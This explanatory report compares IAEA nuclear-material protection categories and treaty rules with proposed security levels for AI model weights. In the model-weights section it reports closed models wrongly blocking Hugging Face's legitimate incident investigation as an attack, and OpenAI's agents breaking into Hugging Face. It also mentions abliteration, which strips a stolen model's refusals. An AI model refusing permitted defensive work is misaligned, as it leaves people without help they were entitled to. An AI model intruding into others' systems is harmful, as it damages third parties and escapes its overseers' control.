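# Graded physical protection of nuclear material and security levels for AI model weights

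## What nuclear material and model weights have in common as targets of theft

Physical protection of nuclear material means keeping plutonium, enriched uranium and related substances safe from thieves and saboteurs. A 1980 convention, its 2005 amendment and the recommendations of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sort the material into three categories, with stronger protection for material that would be more useful to a bomb-maker. In 2024, *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research institute RAND, proposed a similar scale of five security levels for the files that hold an AI model's capabilities. Developers and lawmakers have since begun to use the idea.

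### Fissile material

A nuclear explosive works by a chain reaction, in which a neutron splits an atom, the split releases more neutrons, and those split further atoms. Materials that can sustain this reaction with neutrons of any speed are called fissile. The two most important in practice are uranium-235 and plutonium-239, and both are very hard to make.

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction. Enrichment means raising the share of uranium-235. The two kinds of atom behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so a plant has to separate them by their difference in mass, which is only about 1%. Plants usually spin a uranium gas through long chains of centrifuges, each of which raises the share slightly. Most power reactors use fuel enriched to 3 to 5%. Uranium enriched to 20% or more counts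 as highly enriched, and weapon designers prefer a level near 90%.

Plutonium hardly occurs in nature. It forms in a reactor when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons. Extracting it requires dissolving the intensely radioactive spent fuel and separating out the plutonium chemically, all behind thick shielding.

Either route is expensive and requires large plants. The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, put more than 80% of its spending into Oak Ridge and Hanford, the sites that made the material, and only about 4% into Los Alamos, where scientists designed the weapons. Design is not trivial, especially for plutonium, but the makers of the simplest design, in which a gun barrel fires one piece of highly enriched uranium into another, were so confident in it that the United States used it on Hiroshima without a full test.

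Someone who steals the finished material therefore skips most of the work. The amount needed for a bomb is also small. For its inspections, the IAEA uses 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, as roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out that someone could make a bomb. Eight kilograms of plutonium metal would fit in a half-litre bottle.

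Sabotage is a separate danger from theft. A saboteur attacks the material or the plant in place to spread radioactivity, for instance by wrecking a reactor's cooling. The harm starts on the spot, whereas a theft may lead to harm months later in another country. A material can rank high for one danger and low for the other. Spent fuel, for example, is hard to steal but dangerous if blown up. The three categories grade material by its value to a thief, and states assess sabotage separately. Saboteurs could also delete or quietly corrupt model weights, but RAND's levels deal with theft.

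### Model weights

CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes an AI model's weights as the billions of numerical parameters, adjusted during training, that represent the model's knowledge. Training a language model begins with a program that predicts the next fragment of a text, compares the guess with the real continuation and adjusts every number slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess. The program repeats this over trillions of fragments. Later rounds of training shape how the model answers questions, carries out tasks and refuses requests.

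Producing a model's weights is the expensive part. Meta, one of the few large developers to publish such details, trained its Llama 3.1 405B model in 2024 on up to 16,000 of the best chips then on sale, and the largest developers have since gone well beyond that. The result was 405 billion numbers, which at two bytes each make a file of about 810 gigabytes, small enough to fit on a portable drive. That file also contains the value of the salaries, purchased data and failed experiments that led up to the final run. The main similarity to fissile material is that the costly stage of the work produces something compact, and whoever steals it gets the benefit of that stage without paying for it.

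Besides the saving, a thief escapes the developer's control over how the model is used. Customers of a closed model, one whose weights the developer keeps to itself, send their requests to computers that the developer controls. The developer can refuse a request, watch for patterns of misuse and shut an account. CBS News cites a case in which Anthropic, Claude's developer, found that people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, and banned and reported the accounts. None of these measures work on a copy that runs on someone else's hardware. The holder of the copy can also alter the weights so that the model stops refusing requests, a procedure known as abliteration. They still need enough computing power to run the model, and a large model needs a lot.

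Some developers choose to release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Justin Cappos, a professor of cybersecurity at New York University, told CBS News that the safeguards on such models are "effectively meaningless" because users can bypass them. There is still a serious case for publishing weights. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights, arguing that defenders need models as capable as those of their attackers. In a recent example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The closed models that Hugging Face tried to use in its investigation misclassified the work as an attack and blocked it, so the company turned to open-weight models.

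Stealing the weights of a closed model turns it into something like an open-weight model, at first only for the thief, and the developer has no say in this. If the developer has already published the weights, there is nothing to steal.

### The graded approach

A graded approach sets the strength of protection by how bad the loss would be, who might attempt the theft and how attractive the object is to them. A town library, for example, lends paperbacks to anyone with a card but keeps expensive atlases in the building. If it owns a medieval manuscript, readers see it in a locked room with a librarian present.

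Giving every item the strictest protection would not improve security in practice. For nuclear material, there are too many routine shipments. In the IAEA Bulletin article *A moving target*, Pletukhina puts the number of regular shipments of nuclear and other radioactive material at around 20 million. Most of them have nothing to do with bombs. An armed convoy for every hospital's radiation source would cost an enormous amount and draw trained guards away from the few cargoes that could be used to destroy a city.

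The highest level of protection for model weights is expensive and slows work. Few people may access the file, and it stays on isolated machines, which hinders the researchers who want to improve the model and makes it harder to serve to millions of customers. If anybody can download a model that is at least as capable, the developer gains nothing from these measures. RAND argued that if AI systems improve quickly over a few years, sufficient security for the most capable models will require investments that start well in advance. A developer that spreads its effort evenly across its models will probably spend too much of it on old ones and too little on the newest.

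### The record for nuclear and radioactive material

The IAEA runs an Incident and Trafficking Database, to which states report nuclear and other radioactive material that is outside regulatory control. The database covers incidents since 1993, ranging from illegal possession, attempted sale and smuggling to improper disposal and the discovery of lost sources (IAEA, 2024).

In March 2026 the IAEA published its latest totals, which cover 4,626 incidents from 1993 through 2025. Of these, 730 were thefts or attempted thefts, according to Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026). Almost 55% of those, about 400 cases, took place during authorised transport, and over the past decade the share has risen to nearly 70%. Nuclear Engineering International reports that nobody has recovered the material in more than 59% of the transport cases,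 or roughly 240 thefts.

Most of the incidents in those numbers involved no nuclear material, so 240 is not a count of missing bomb parts. Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026) reports that about 60% of all incidents involved radioactive sources and other non-nuclear material, 26% involved contaminated items such as scrap metal, and 14% involved nuclear material. Most of the lost or stolen items were sources for industry, medicine or analysis. Such a source can injure or kill the people who handle it, and someone could scatter its contents with ordinary explosives, but it cannot undergo a nuclear explosion. Some thieves do not know what they have taken. In December 2013, men in Mexico hijacked a truck carrying a cobalt-60 source from a hospital, and police found the source two days later in a field, out of its shielding.

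Even the 14% overstates the danger, because "nuclear material" includes natural, depleted and low-enriched uranium, none of which can be made into a bomb without further processing. Thefts of weapon-usable material are rare but have happened. In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, an engineer at the Luch research institute near Moscow, stole about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from his workplace, a little at a time over several months. This was far less than a bomb requires. Smirnov was authorized to be in the building, and the police found him more or less by chance.

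The IAEA also sorts the 4,626 incidents by motive. It found a confirmed or likely link to trafficking or malicious use in 359 of them, nearly 8%. About 68% had no such link, and for the remaining 24% the reporting state supplied too little information to tell. The share with a confirmed or likely link was lower in 2024, when IAEA (2025) counted 147 incidents, three of them in that group and 21 undetermined. These counts are minimums because they include only what governments notice and choose to report.

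### The record for model weights

Nothing comparable exists for weights. The public record consists of a few leaks, a few breaches and a good deal of silence.

The best-known leak is that of LLaMA, a language model that Meta released in February 2023 to researchers who applied for access. Within about a week, somebody had posted the weights for anyone to download. Nearly a year later, a model by the French company Mistral appeared on Hugging Face under another name. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. Neither leak required breaking into the developer's systems, because both companies had already given the files to outsiders. The losses were also modest, since Meta went on to publish LLaMA's successors itself and Mensch described the leaked Mistral model as an old one.

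The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review by a large international panel of experts, found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025.

That statement now needs a qualification. In October 2026 intruders twice broke into the systems of Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 business customers. According to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), the first intruders misused the company's internal credentials, and the breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that the second breach began at an outside cloud provider that hosted the company's research machines. From there the attackers reached Fireworks' development machines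 on 24 October and ran their own program. Inc. Russia lists model weights among the data the company described as compromised.

So criminals have probably obtained some weights, but it is unclear whose they are or how capable the models are. Fireworks serves open-weight models and its customers' own models, and none of these accounts mentions the unpublished weights of a leading developer. Fireworks attributed the first breach to a known criminal group that works for money, and has not identified the second group of attackers. This theft from a hosting company is weak evidence about how well OpenAI or Anthropic would resist a foreign intelligence service.

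People often confuse two other practices with weight theft. One is distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of someone else's. OpenAI and Anthropic have accused Chinese firms, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, of doing this on a large scale. Distillation transfers some of the model's ability but not its weights. The other is account hijacking, or "LLMjacking", in which criminals use stolen credentials to run models at the victim's expense. Greig cites investigators at Google and its security subsidiary Mandiant who saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day. The victim can cut off the criminals' access by revoking the credentials, but a developer cannot revoke a stolen copy of the weights.

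The most direct attempt to fill the gap in the record has come from Congress. On 30 September 2026 Ro Khanna, who represents Silicon Valley and is the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to gain illegal access to their weights, and for an account of their defences. Alper notes in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters report on the letters, that few cases of such theft are known. Khanna wrote that a single successful theft by China could wipe out the American lead, and that one by a hostile non-state group could endanger humanity as a whole. The companies did not immediately respond to Reuters.

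It is hard to judge how reassuring such a short list is. A careful inventory can show that plutonium is missing, but copying model weights leaves the originals intact. A developer that does discover the copying also has commercial reasons to keep quiet.

The argument for borrowing from the nuclear scheme is that the two targets are alike. Both contain the hardest part of a dangerous capability in a form a person could carry, and both range from harmless to catastrophic, so they need different levels of protection. But the nuclear rules were developed for a metal, which has mass and a fixed usefulness and can be in only one place at a time. A file of model weights has none of these properties, so the comparison holds only to the extent that the nuclear rules don't depend on them.

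## The convention, its 2005 amendment and the IAEA recommendations

The two main documents on nuclear physical protection are the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material (CPPNM) and INFCIRC/225. The CPPNM is a treaty that binds the states that join it, and it mainly covers what they must protect and which acts they must punish. INFCIRC/225 is a set of IAEA recommendations that are not binding on their own, but they contain most of the practical detail on how to guard nuclear material, including the use of fences, guards, alarms and searches.

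### The original convention

Negotiators finished the convention in October 1979. It opened for signature on 3 March 1980 and entered into force on 8 February 1987. It covers only material for peaceful purposes, and its standards of protection apply only while that material is in international transport. According to *Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material (CPPNM)*, an overview by the American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, the scope is narrow because states held during the negotiations that security within their borders was their own business.

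Annex II of the convention sorts nuclear material into three categories by type, form and quantity, and Annex I sets the protection required for each. While a shipment is in storage, for example, Category III material must be kept in an area with controlled access, and Category I material requires vetted staff and guards in close contact with a response force. States may not export or import nuclear material, or let it cross their territory, without assurances that it will receive this protection in transit.

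The rule also affects countries outside the convention, since a party may not buy from them without the same assurances. In the United States, for example, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear plants, lists the convention's parties in its security rules. A company that imports nuclear material from a country not on the list has to notify the NRC in advance and make sure the shipment is protected.

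The rest of the convention mostly concerns crime. Parties must make it an offence to steal nuclear material, to obtain it by fraud or threats, or to handle it without authority in a way likely to cause death, serious injury or substantial damage. If someone steals material in one country and flees to another, the second country must either extradite the suspect or put the case before its own prosecutors. When material is stolen, parties must also warn any other states that appear to be affected and help to recover it.

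Unlike the transport standards, these duties covered material inside a country from the start. A state that joined in 1987 had to treat theft of nuclear material from a civilian laboratory as a crime, but it could decide for itself how well to protect the laboratory.

### What the amendment added

Efforts to amend the convention began before the attacks of 11 September 2001. *Developments in the IAEA's Nuclear Security Series and Physical Protection Guidance Document* (Everton, Bayer and Carlson, 2010), written by three staff members of Australia's nuclear security regulator, recounts that Australia and other parties had been pressing for a review since about 1999 and that a group of experts recommended an amendment in May 2001. The attacks made the amendment more urgent, and people often trace it to them, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative does. Drafting began in December 2001, and a conference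 in Vienna adopted the amendment on 8 July 2005.

The amended treaty, which Centre for International Law's *2005 Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (2005) prints in full, adds "and Nuclear Facilities" to its title. It extends to peaceful nuclear material in domestic use, storage and transport, and to the facilities that hold it, and it covers sabotage as well as theft. Each party must run a protection regime that aims to prevent theft and sabotage, find and recover missing material, and limit the radiological harm if sabotage succeeds. If a facility is sabotaged, its state must inform any state that the radiation is likely to reach.

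The levels in Annex I still apply only to international transport. The amendment sets no equivalent standards for material that stays within a country. States must instead apply twelve Fundamental Principles, but only "insofar as is reasonable and practicable".

| Fundamental Principle | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| A. Responsibility of the state | The state alone is responsible for its protection regime |
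| B. International transport | The state remains responsible for a shipment until another state properly takes over |
| C. Laws and regulations | The state sets requirements, issues licences, carries out inspections and imposes effective sanctions |
| D. Competent authority | A regulator has enough power, skill and money, and is independent of bodies that promote nuclear energy |
| E. Licence holders | Operators and shippers have the prime responsibility for carrying out protection |
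| F. Security culture | Every organisation involved gives security due priority |
| G. Threat | Protection follows the state's current view of the threat |
| H. Graded approach | Protection varies with the threat, the material and the possible consequences |
| I. Defence in depth | An attacker has to get past several layers of protection |
| J. Quality assurance | Checks give confidence that security measures meet the requirements |
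| K. Contingency plans | Operators and authorities prepare for theft and sabotage, and practise their response |
| L. Confidentiality | The state protects information that could help an attacker |

Principle H sets out the treaty's graded approach, under which requirements should take into account the current threat, "the relative attractiveness, the nature of the material and potential consequences" of theft or sabotage. Because the threat is one of these factors, the right level of protection can change while the material stays the same. For example, if the police learn that an armed group is looking for plutonium, the state has a reason to strengthen the guard on an existing plutonium store.

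Principle H contains no quantities and does not mention the three categories, so a state could use a different table for its domestic sites and still comply. A state may also exempt material from the regime if it reasonably decides, after weighing much the same factors, that the material doesn't need to be covered. Such material should still be handled with "prudent management practice", the treaty's term for ordinary care.

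### Entry into force and the 2022 review

The amendment entered into force on 8 May 2016, almost eleven years after its adoption. The original convention required two-thirds of its parties to ratify the amendment first, and that number grew as more countries joined the convention, reaching 102 by 2016. Ratifications by countries with no nuclear industry counted as much as those by France or Russia, but these countries had little reason to hurry.

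Many states also had to change their criminal law or set up a regulator before they could ratify. In the United States, the Senate gave its consent in 2008, but Congress did not pass the necessary legislation until June 2015, and ratification followed on 31 July. Until then, the United States found it hard to press others to ratify. Leaders at a nuclear security summit in Seoul in 2012 had aimed for entry into force by 2014, yet by late October 2015 only 89 states had ratified. Another summit, held in Washington the following spring, helped secure the last ratifications needed. Six states ratified between 30 March and 1 April 2016, and a week later the total reached 102.

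As of July 2025, according to the IAEA's *Marking a Milestone*, the convention had 165 parties, and 138 of them had also joined the amendment. The other 27 have only the duties in the original convention. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* lists the amendment's parties and marks those with working nuclear power plants. The list includes nearly every country that generates nuclear power. The most obvious exception is Iran, which has a power reactor at Bushehr. Egypt, which is building its first plant, is not on the list either.

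The parties held their first review conference in Vienna from 28 March to 1 April 2022. They concluded that the amended convention was adequate in the circumstances of the time, and agreed to meet again. Russian troops had seized Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant earlier in March, and at the conference the American ambassador, Bonnie Jenkins, called Russia's actions at Ukrainian plants "brazen and irresponsible". The amendment does not cover such actions, because international humanitarian law governs what armed forces do during an armed conflict.

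Not much has changed since, though a handful of countries have joined the amendment. South Africa, which has long kept highly enriched uranium from its dismantled weapons programme, joined in February 2024, and Mongolia joined in April 2025. The second review conference is due in April 2027 (EU, 2026).

### How recommendations acquire legal force

INFCIRC is short for "information circular", the series in which the IAEA publishes documents for its member states. A panel of experts wrote the first recommendations in 1972, and the IAEA issued a revised version as INFCIRC/225 in 1975. The IAEA revised it again in 1977, 1989, 1993, 1999 and 2011. The 2011 version, Revision 5, is also number 13 in the IAEA's Nuclear Security Series, according to *Nuclear Security Recommendations on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Materials* (2012), a set of training slides from Sandia National Laboratories,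 an American government laboratory.

The recommendations and the treaty have influenced each other. The convention's drafters used the category table from the 1977 revision of the recommendations, and the IAEA then adjusted later revisions to fit the convention. The 1999 revision added a chapter on sabotage and introduced the design basis threat, the state's description of the attackers that a site must be able to defeat. Experts drew the twelve Fundamental Principles from that revision, so the 2005 amendment turned ideas from a voluntary document into treaty obligations. Revision 5 follows the structure of the amended convention and adds material on finding stolen nuclear material.

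The recommendations have stayed voluntary. Under the 1989 revision, *The Physical Protection of Nuclear Material*, they "provide guidance but are not mandatory upon a State", and the IAEA advises states on request but has no responsibility for supervising or controlling their systems.

States have nevertheless made the text binding through trade. Everton and his co-authors explain that all of Australia's uranium supply agreements require the buyer to apply INFCIRC/225 to the material. American and Canadian agreements contain similar terms. The requirement still applies after delivery, and a buyer that neglected it would break an agreement with the supplier's government and could lose future deliveries.

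Most of these agreements only name the standard, but some also let the supplier check that it is met. An arrangement between the United States and India on reprocessing (the chemical separation of plutonium from spent fuel) allows consultation visits to the plants. The visitors can look at the perimeter, the entry points and the central alarm station, and the two sides then finalise a confidential report. This is quite close to an inspection, though it covers only a few plants and depends on an agreement between two governments.

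This legal use has influenced the text. Recommendations in the Nuclear Security Series are supposed to be fairly general, with practical detail in separate guides. Everton and colleagues report that the drafters of Revision 5 kept the detail in because supply agreements need a document precise enough to serve as a standard. WNTI's *Chair's report* (2025), a nuclear transport trade body's summary of an IAEA committee meeting, lists the physical protection recommendations among four basic documents under revision, so the drafters of the next version will probably face the same choice.

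A country that makes its own fuel and imports none owes these duties to no supplier. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which exporting countries agree on common rules, had discussed widening exporters' role by having them seek and verify good security in the countries they supply. Disagreements between the United States and Russia have blocked progress, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Sustaining Attention on the Security of Nuclear Materials* (2025).

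National licensing has a wider reach. A government can copy the recommendations in INFCIRC/225 into its regulations and refuse a licence to any operator who does not meet them, which makes them binding on operators. INFCIRC/225 is therefore a closer precedent than the convention for RAND's security levels, which also began as voluntary recommendations.

### The state, the regulator and the operator

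The Fundamental Principles divide the work among three parties. The state uses its intelligence services and police to evaluate the threat, and it passes the laws. A competent authority, the treaty's name for the regulator, turns those laws into requirements and grants licences. The licence holder, usually the company or institute that runs the site, carries out the protection. For transport, the licence holder is the shipper.

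In practice, an operator applying for a licence writes a security plan that describes how its barriers, alarms, staff checks and guards would meet the requirements against the threat the state has defined. The regulator reviews the plan, asks for changes and approves it. Once the site is running, inspectors check it against the plan, and the regulator can impose penalties or withdraw the licence.

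There are good reasons to keep these jobs apart. A company doesn't know everything an intelligence service knows about terrorist groups, and it has a financial interest in assuming a weak attacker. But it knows its own building far better than any ministry, including which doors people prop open. The regulator needs some distance from the industry, which is why Principle D separates it from any body whose job is to promote nuclear energy.

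The operator has "prime" responsibility, but not all of it. It must maintain the fence, for example, and the regulator can punish it for failing to. Internationally, however, responsibility for a State's regime "rests entirely with that State", so a neighbouring country worried about the fence has to raise the matter with the government.

### How much the rules leave to states

The main objection to this system is that nobody from outside has a right to check it. The convention does not provide for security inspections. IAEA inspectors do visit nuclear sites under separate agreements, called safeguards, but only to verify that the state itself isn't diverting material to weapons. They count and measure the plutonium, and have no mandate to assess how well it is guarded. The IAEA also offers advisory missions, in which foreign experts spend about two weeks reviewing a country's security arrangements,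 but only at that country's invitation. France had one in 2011 and a follow-up in 2018.

A party that believes another is neglecting its duties has few remedies. The convention lets parties take disputes to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but states can opt out of this procedure. China, France, Russia, Israel and Pakistan, all of which have nuclear weapons, are among the states that opted out.

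A larger gap is that the convention doesn't apply to military material, which includes most of the world's highly enriched uranium. The amendment addresses this material only in the preamble, where the parties express the understanding that it receives "stringent physical protection" and will continue to. This imposes no duty on the states that have nuclear weapons.

Even for civilian material within its own borders, each state assesses the threat itself and decides what protection is reasonable and practicable. Two countries can therefore hold the same amount of plutonium, protect it very differently and both claim to comply. Weak protection in one country may harm another. Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, acknowledged this in his preface to the 1989 recommendations, writing that other states could not be indifferent to how well a government protected its material.

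Governments reply by citing sovereignty and secrecy. Protecting a plutonium store involves armed guards, police powers and secret intelligence, which states are especially reluctant to put under foreign supervision. A report on a site's weak points would also be very useful to a thief. Article 6 of the convention, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Security* (2026), therefore frees states from any duty to share information that would endanger their security or the protection of the material.

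Secrecy is a sound reason to limit publication, but a weak reason to refuse inspections. Safeguards inspectors already see sensitive plants and keep what they learn confidential, and the arrangement between the United States and India also relies on confidential reports. Sovereignty is a more serious obstacle to inspections. The 2005 amendment left much to national judgement and still took almost eleven years to enter into force. An amendment with compulsory inspections would probably have attracted fewer parties, and the countries that hold the most material might not have joined.

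## How the category table sets protection for nuclear material

The convention and INFCIRC/225 use almost the same table to categorize nuclear material, and a site's protection against theft depends mostly on where its material falls in that table. The current version comes from Revision 5 of INFCIRC/225, the IAEA's *Nuclear Security Recommendations on Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities* (2011). The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reprints it in its export rules as *Appendix M to Part 110*.

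### The table and its four inputs

| Unirradiated material | Category I | Category II | Category III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | At least 2 kg | Over 500 g, under 2 kg | Over 15 g, up to 500 g |
| Uranium-233 | At least 2 kg | Over 500 g, under 2 kg | Over 15 g, up to 500 g |
| Uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 20% or more | At least 5 kg | Over 1 kg, under 5 kg | Over 15 g, up to 1 kg |
| Uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 10% or more but less than 20% | No amount | At least 10 kg | Over 1 kg, under 10 kg |
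| Uranium-235 in uranium enriched above the natural level but less than 10% | No amount | No amount | At least 10 kg |

To use the table, an operator needs to know the material's element, isotope and quantity, and whether it has been irradiated. Isotopes are versions of an element whose atoms differ in mass, such as uranium-235 and uranium-238.

The table sets the same limits for all mixtures of plutonium isotopes, except plutonium with more than 80% plutonium-238. Space agencies use that material as a heat source, and it runs too hot to be practical in a bomb. Uranium-233, which forms in a reactor when thorium absorbs neutrons, has the same limits as plutonium, but few sites hold any.

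The table divides uranium more finely, by enrichment, because most of the world's stock can't be used in a bomb without further enrichment. The more uranium-238 is mixed with the uranium-235, the larger and heavier a bomb would have to be, and at the enrichment levels used in most power reactors no bomb is possible. The quantity limits therefore become more lenient as enrichment falls, and uranium in the lowest band is never placed in a stricter category than Category III.

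The kilograms in the uranium rows refer to uranium-235 alone. One fresh fuel assembly for a large power reactor holds roughly 500 kg of uranium. At 4.5% enrichment, about 22.5 kg of that is uranium-235, and the assembly falls in Category III.

The table accounts for irradiation because a strongly radioactive object is hard to carry off. Its limits apply to material that gives off no more than 1 gray per hour (a gray is a unit of absorbed radiation), measured one metre away without shielding. Spent fuel from ordinary power reactors normally belongs in Category II, and other fuel may drop one category while its radiation stays above 1 gray per hour at that distance.

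Material below Category III needs only prudent management practice. This group includes 15 g of plutonium or less, and natural and depleted uranium in any quantity. A thousand tonnes of natural uranium therefore ranks below 16 g of plutonium.

The table does not account for the material's chemical form or dilution. States may consider both, and the US Department of Energy bases its own scale of attractiveness levels on them.

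The strength of the building should not affect the category either. British operators used to argue that Category III material needed only the protection of the level below, because it was in a robust vault and a thief would have to remove a large mass of it. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation no longer accepts this argument, according to its guidance for inspectors, *Categorisation for Theft* (2025). The argument was reasonable when operators had to follow fixed standards written for the worst case. Now that they can propose their own measures, it risks becoming circular, since a strong vault would justify a low category, which would then justify a weaker vault.

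### Why Category I starts below a bomb's worth

IAEA inspectors use larger amounts, called significant quantities, which are 8 kg of plutonium or uranium-233 and 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The Category I limit is a quarter of the significant quantity for plutonium and a fifth for highly enriched uranium.

One good reason for a lower limit is that a thief may steal more than once. If Category I began at 8 kg, a country could keep 7 kg of plutonium at each of several sites under Category II protection, and two robberies would yield more than a significant quantity. With the limit at 2 kg, a group that robbed only Category II stores would need at least five successful thefts to collect 8 kg, and the other sites would probably be on alert after the first.

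The significant quantities are rough planning figures that allow for material lost in processing, so a smaller amount could work. In 1994 the US Department of Energy declassified the statement that 4 kg of plutonium is hypothetically enough for one nuclear explosive device, which is half the IAEA's figure but twice the Category I limit.

Measurement error also limits how low an inspection goal can be set. A large reprocessing plant handles tonnes of plutonium a year, and the errors in measuring it can add up to many kilograms, so inspectors could not meet a goal of 2 kg there. A low limit for physical protection costs money, but guards can protect a store without measuring its contents that precisely.

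### Three examples

Suppose a laboratory holds 4 kg of uranium-235 in about 4.4 kg of uranium enriched to 90%. Because the enrichment is above 20%, the limits for Category II are 1 kg and 5 kg of uranium-235, and the material falls in that category. Another kilogram of uranium-235 in the same form would bring the total to 5 kg and put the material in Category I.

A research reactor with 60 kg of uranium enriched to 19.75% has 11.85 kg of uranium-235. This is more than twice the Category I threshold for highly enriched uranium, but the material is in Category II because the table has a separate band for enrichment from 10% to below 20%. At exactly 20%, the same 60 kg would contain only 150 g more uranium-235 but would be in Category I, the strictest category. This helps to explain why makers of research reactor fuel stop just short of 20%.

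Uranium does not abruptly become usable in a bomb at 20% enrichment. Scott Kemp and colleagues argued in *Science* in 2024 that several hundred kilograms to a tonne of uranium at 19.75% could be enough for a bomb. The table would still put a tonne of it in Category II. A tonne is much harder to steal than a few kilograms, but a state with a large store of such fuel has good reason to protect it better than the table requires.

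In the third case, a site has three buildings that each hold 0.9 kg of unirradiated plutonium. Each building on its own is in Category II, but together they hold 2.7 kg, which is a Category I quantity. Under paragraph 4.8 of Revision 5, an operator may protect part of a site at a different level from the rest if the regulator agrees, but may also have to add up the material in several buildings.

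Under the IAEA's *Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities*, a 2018 guide to applying Revision 5, the test is whether an adversary could take the whole amount in a single attack. If the three buildings stand close together behind one fence, an adversary probably could, and the operator should protect the plutonium as Category I. The regulator may accept the lower category if the buildings have separate protection systems and the guards can deal with attacks on all of them, or if different groups of employees control the buildings, so that no insider can reach more than one. The operator can also move all the plutonium into one building, which then needs Category I protection, while the other two no longer need any for plutonium.

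British law is stricter on this point. Operators must add up all the material of the same kind on their premises. ONR also tells its inspectors to consider an insider who removes small quantities from several places over a long period. Leonid Smirnov, for instance, stole about 50 g of highly enriched uranium at a time from Luch. Each portion was a Category III quantity, but the 1.5 kg he accumulated was a Category II quantity.

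Many sites hold more than one of the materials in the table. For these, the IAEA offers a simple sum, with all masses in grams:

(plutonium + uranium-233) ÷ 2,000 + (uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium) ÷ 5,000

A result of 1 or more means Category I. In one of the guide's examples, a site has 1 kg of plutonium and 4 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Either would be in Category II by itself, but the sum is 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3, so together they are in Category I. With 500 g of plutonium and 2.5 kg of uranium-235, the result is 0.75. The operator then repeats the sum with the Category II limits, 500 g and 1 kg, and gets 1 + 2.5 = 3.5, so the material is in Category II. States may use other formulas, but any sensible one has to prevent an operator from staying below the limits by holding small amounts of several materials.

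### What each category adds

The protective measures in Revision 5 are cumulative. Paragraphs 4.13 to 4.20 apply to all three categories, paragraphs 4.21 to 4.35 to Categories I and II, and paragraphs 4.36 to 4.49 to Category I alone. In total, eight paragraphs apply to Category III material and 37 to Category I material. Sites are laid out in the same way, with each stricter area inside the previous one.

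**Category III.** The operator should keep the material in a limited access area, a designated place that only authorised people may enter. A locked building on a fenced industrial site could qualify. The operator also needs a way to detect intruders and enough guards or police to respond, though they may come from outside. Keys and computerised access lists need protection too, because someone who copies a key or adds a name to the list can enter without breaking in.

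**Category II** material should be in a protected area inside the limited access area. The protected area is surrounded by a physical barrier with sensors that detect intruders and a means, such as cameras, of finding out what set off an alarm. The barrier should also delay an intruder long enough for guards to respond. There should be as few entrances as possible. Guards check the identity of everyone who enters and search people, vehicles and packages for weapons or tools on the way in and for nuclear material on the way out. Only people whose trustworthiness the operator has established may be in the area without an escort.

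The alarms go to a central alarm station staffed at all hours. The station should have a power supply that an intruder cannot interrupt and more than one way of contacting the response force. Guards are on duty around the clock and patrol at random times, so that a thief cannot predict their rounds. The operator also has to test the system regularly. Moving up to Category II is a large step for a small institute that has only held Category III material, because a lock and an arrangement with the local police are no longer enough.

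**Category I** material should be kept in an inner area within the protected area, with its own access controls, alarms and barriers. Vehicle barriers keep a truck from driving up to the inner area or through its wall. When nobody is working with the material, it goes into a strong room, a hardened store that stays locked and alarmed. An outside attacker has to get through the site boundary, the protected area's barrier, the inner area's wall and the strong room to reach the plutonium, and then get back out with it.

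Barriers do little to stop an employee who has permission to enter, so the inner area should be under constant surveillance whenever people are in it. The usual method is the two-person rule, in which two authorised people work together and each knows enough about the task to notice if the other does something wrong. A technician who wanted to steal plutonium would then need an accomplice. The rule does not help if both people are dishonest or if one is not paying attention. Exit searches and entry records provide another check, and mock attacks at least once a year test the whole arrangement.

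Because the requirements are cumulative, a Category I operator cannot make up for a missing fence with a thicker strong room. Someone who reaches the strong room without triggering an alarm may have all night to open it. Sensors on the fence do little good if thieves can leave with the material before anyone arrives.

The recommendations set few numbers for these measures and do not fix the height of the fence, the number of guards or the minutes of delay. The IAEA's *Guidance and considerations for implementation of INFCIRC/225/Rev.3* (1997), written for an earlier revision, calls it neither realistic nor proper to expect identical protection everywhere, partly because response forces take longer to arrive in some countries than in others. A site next to an army base can manage with less delay than one an hour from the nearest armed police.

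Lackner (2025) reports in *Recommendations for the ongoing revision of IAEA NSS No 13* that many regulators say they follow the spirit of Revision 5 but not necessarily every word, especially in countries with advanced nuclear programmes. These countries may set a result that the operator must achieve and let the operator choose the measures. This approach suits unusual buildings better than a checklist does, but makes it harder for an outsider to tell whether two Category I stores are equally safe.

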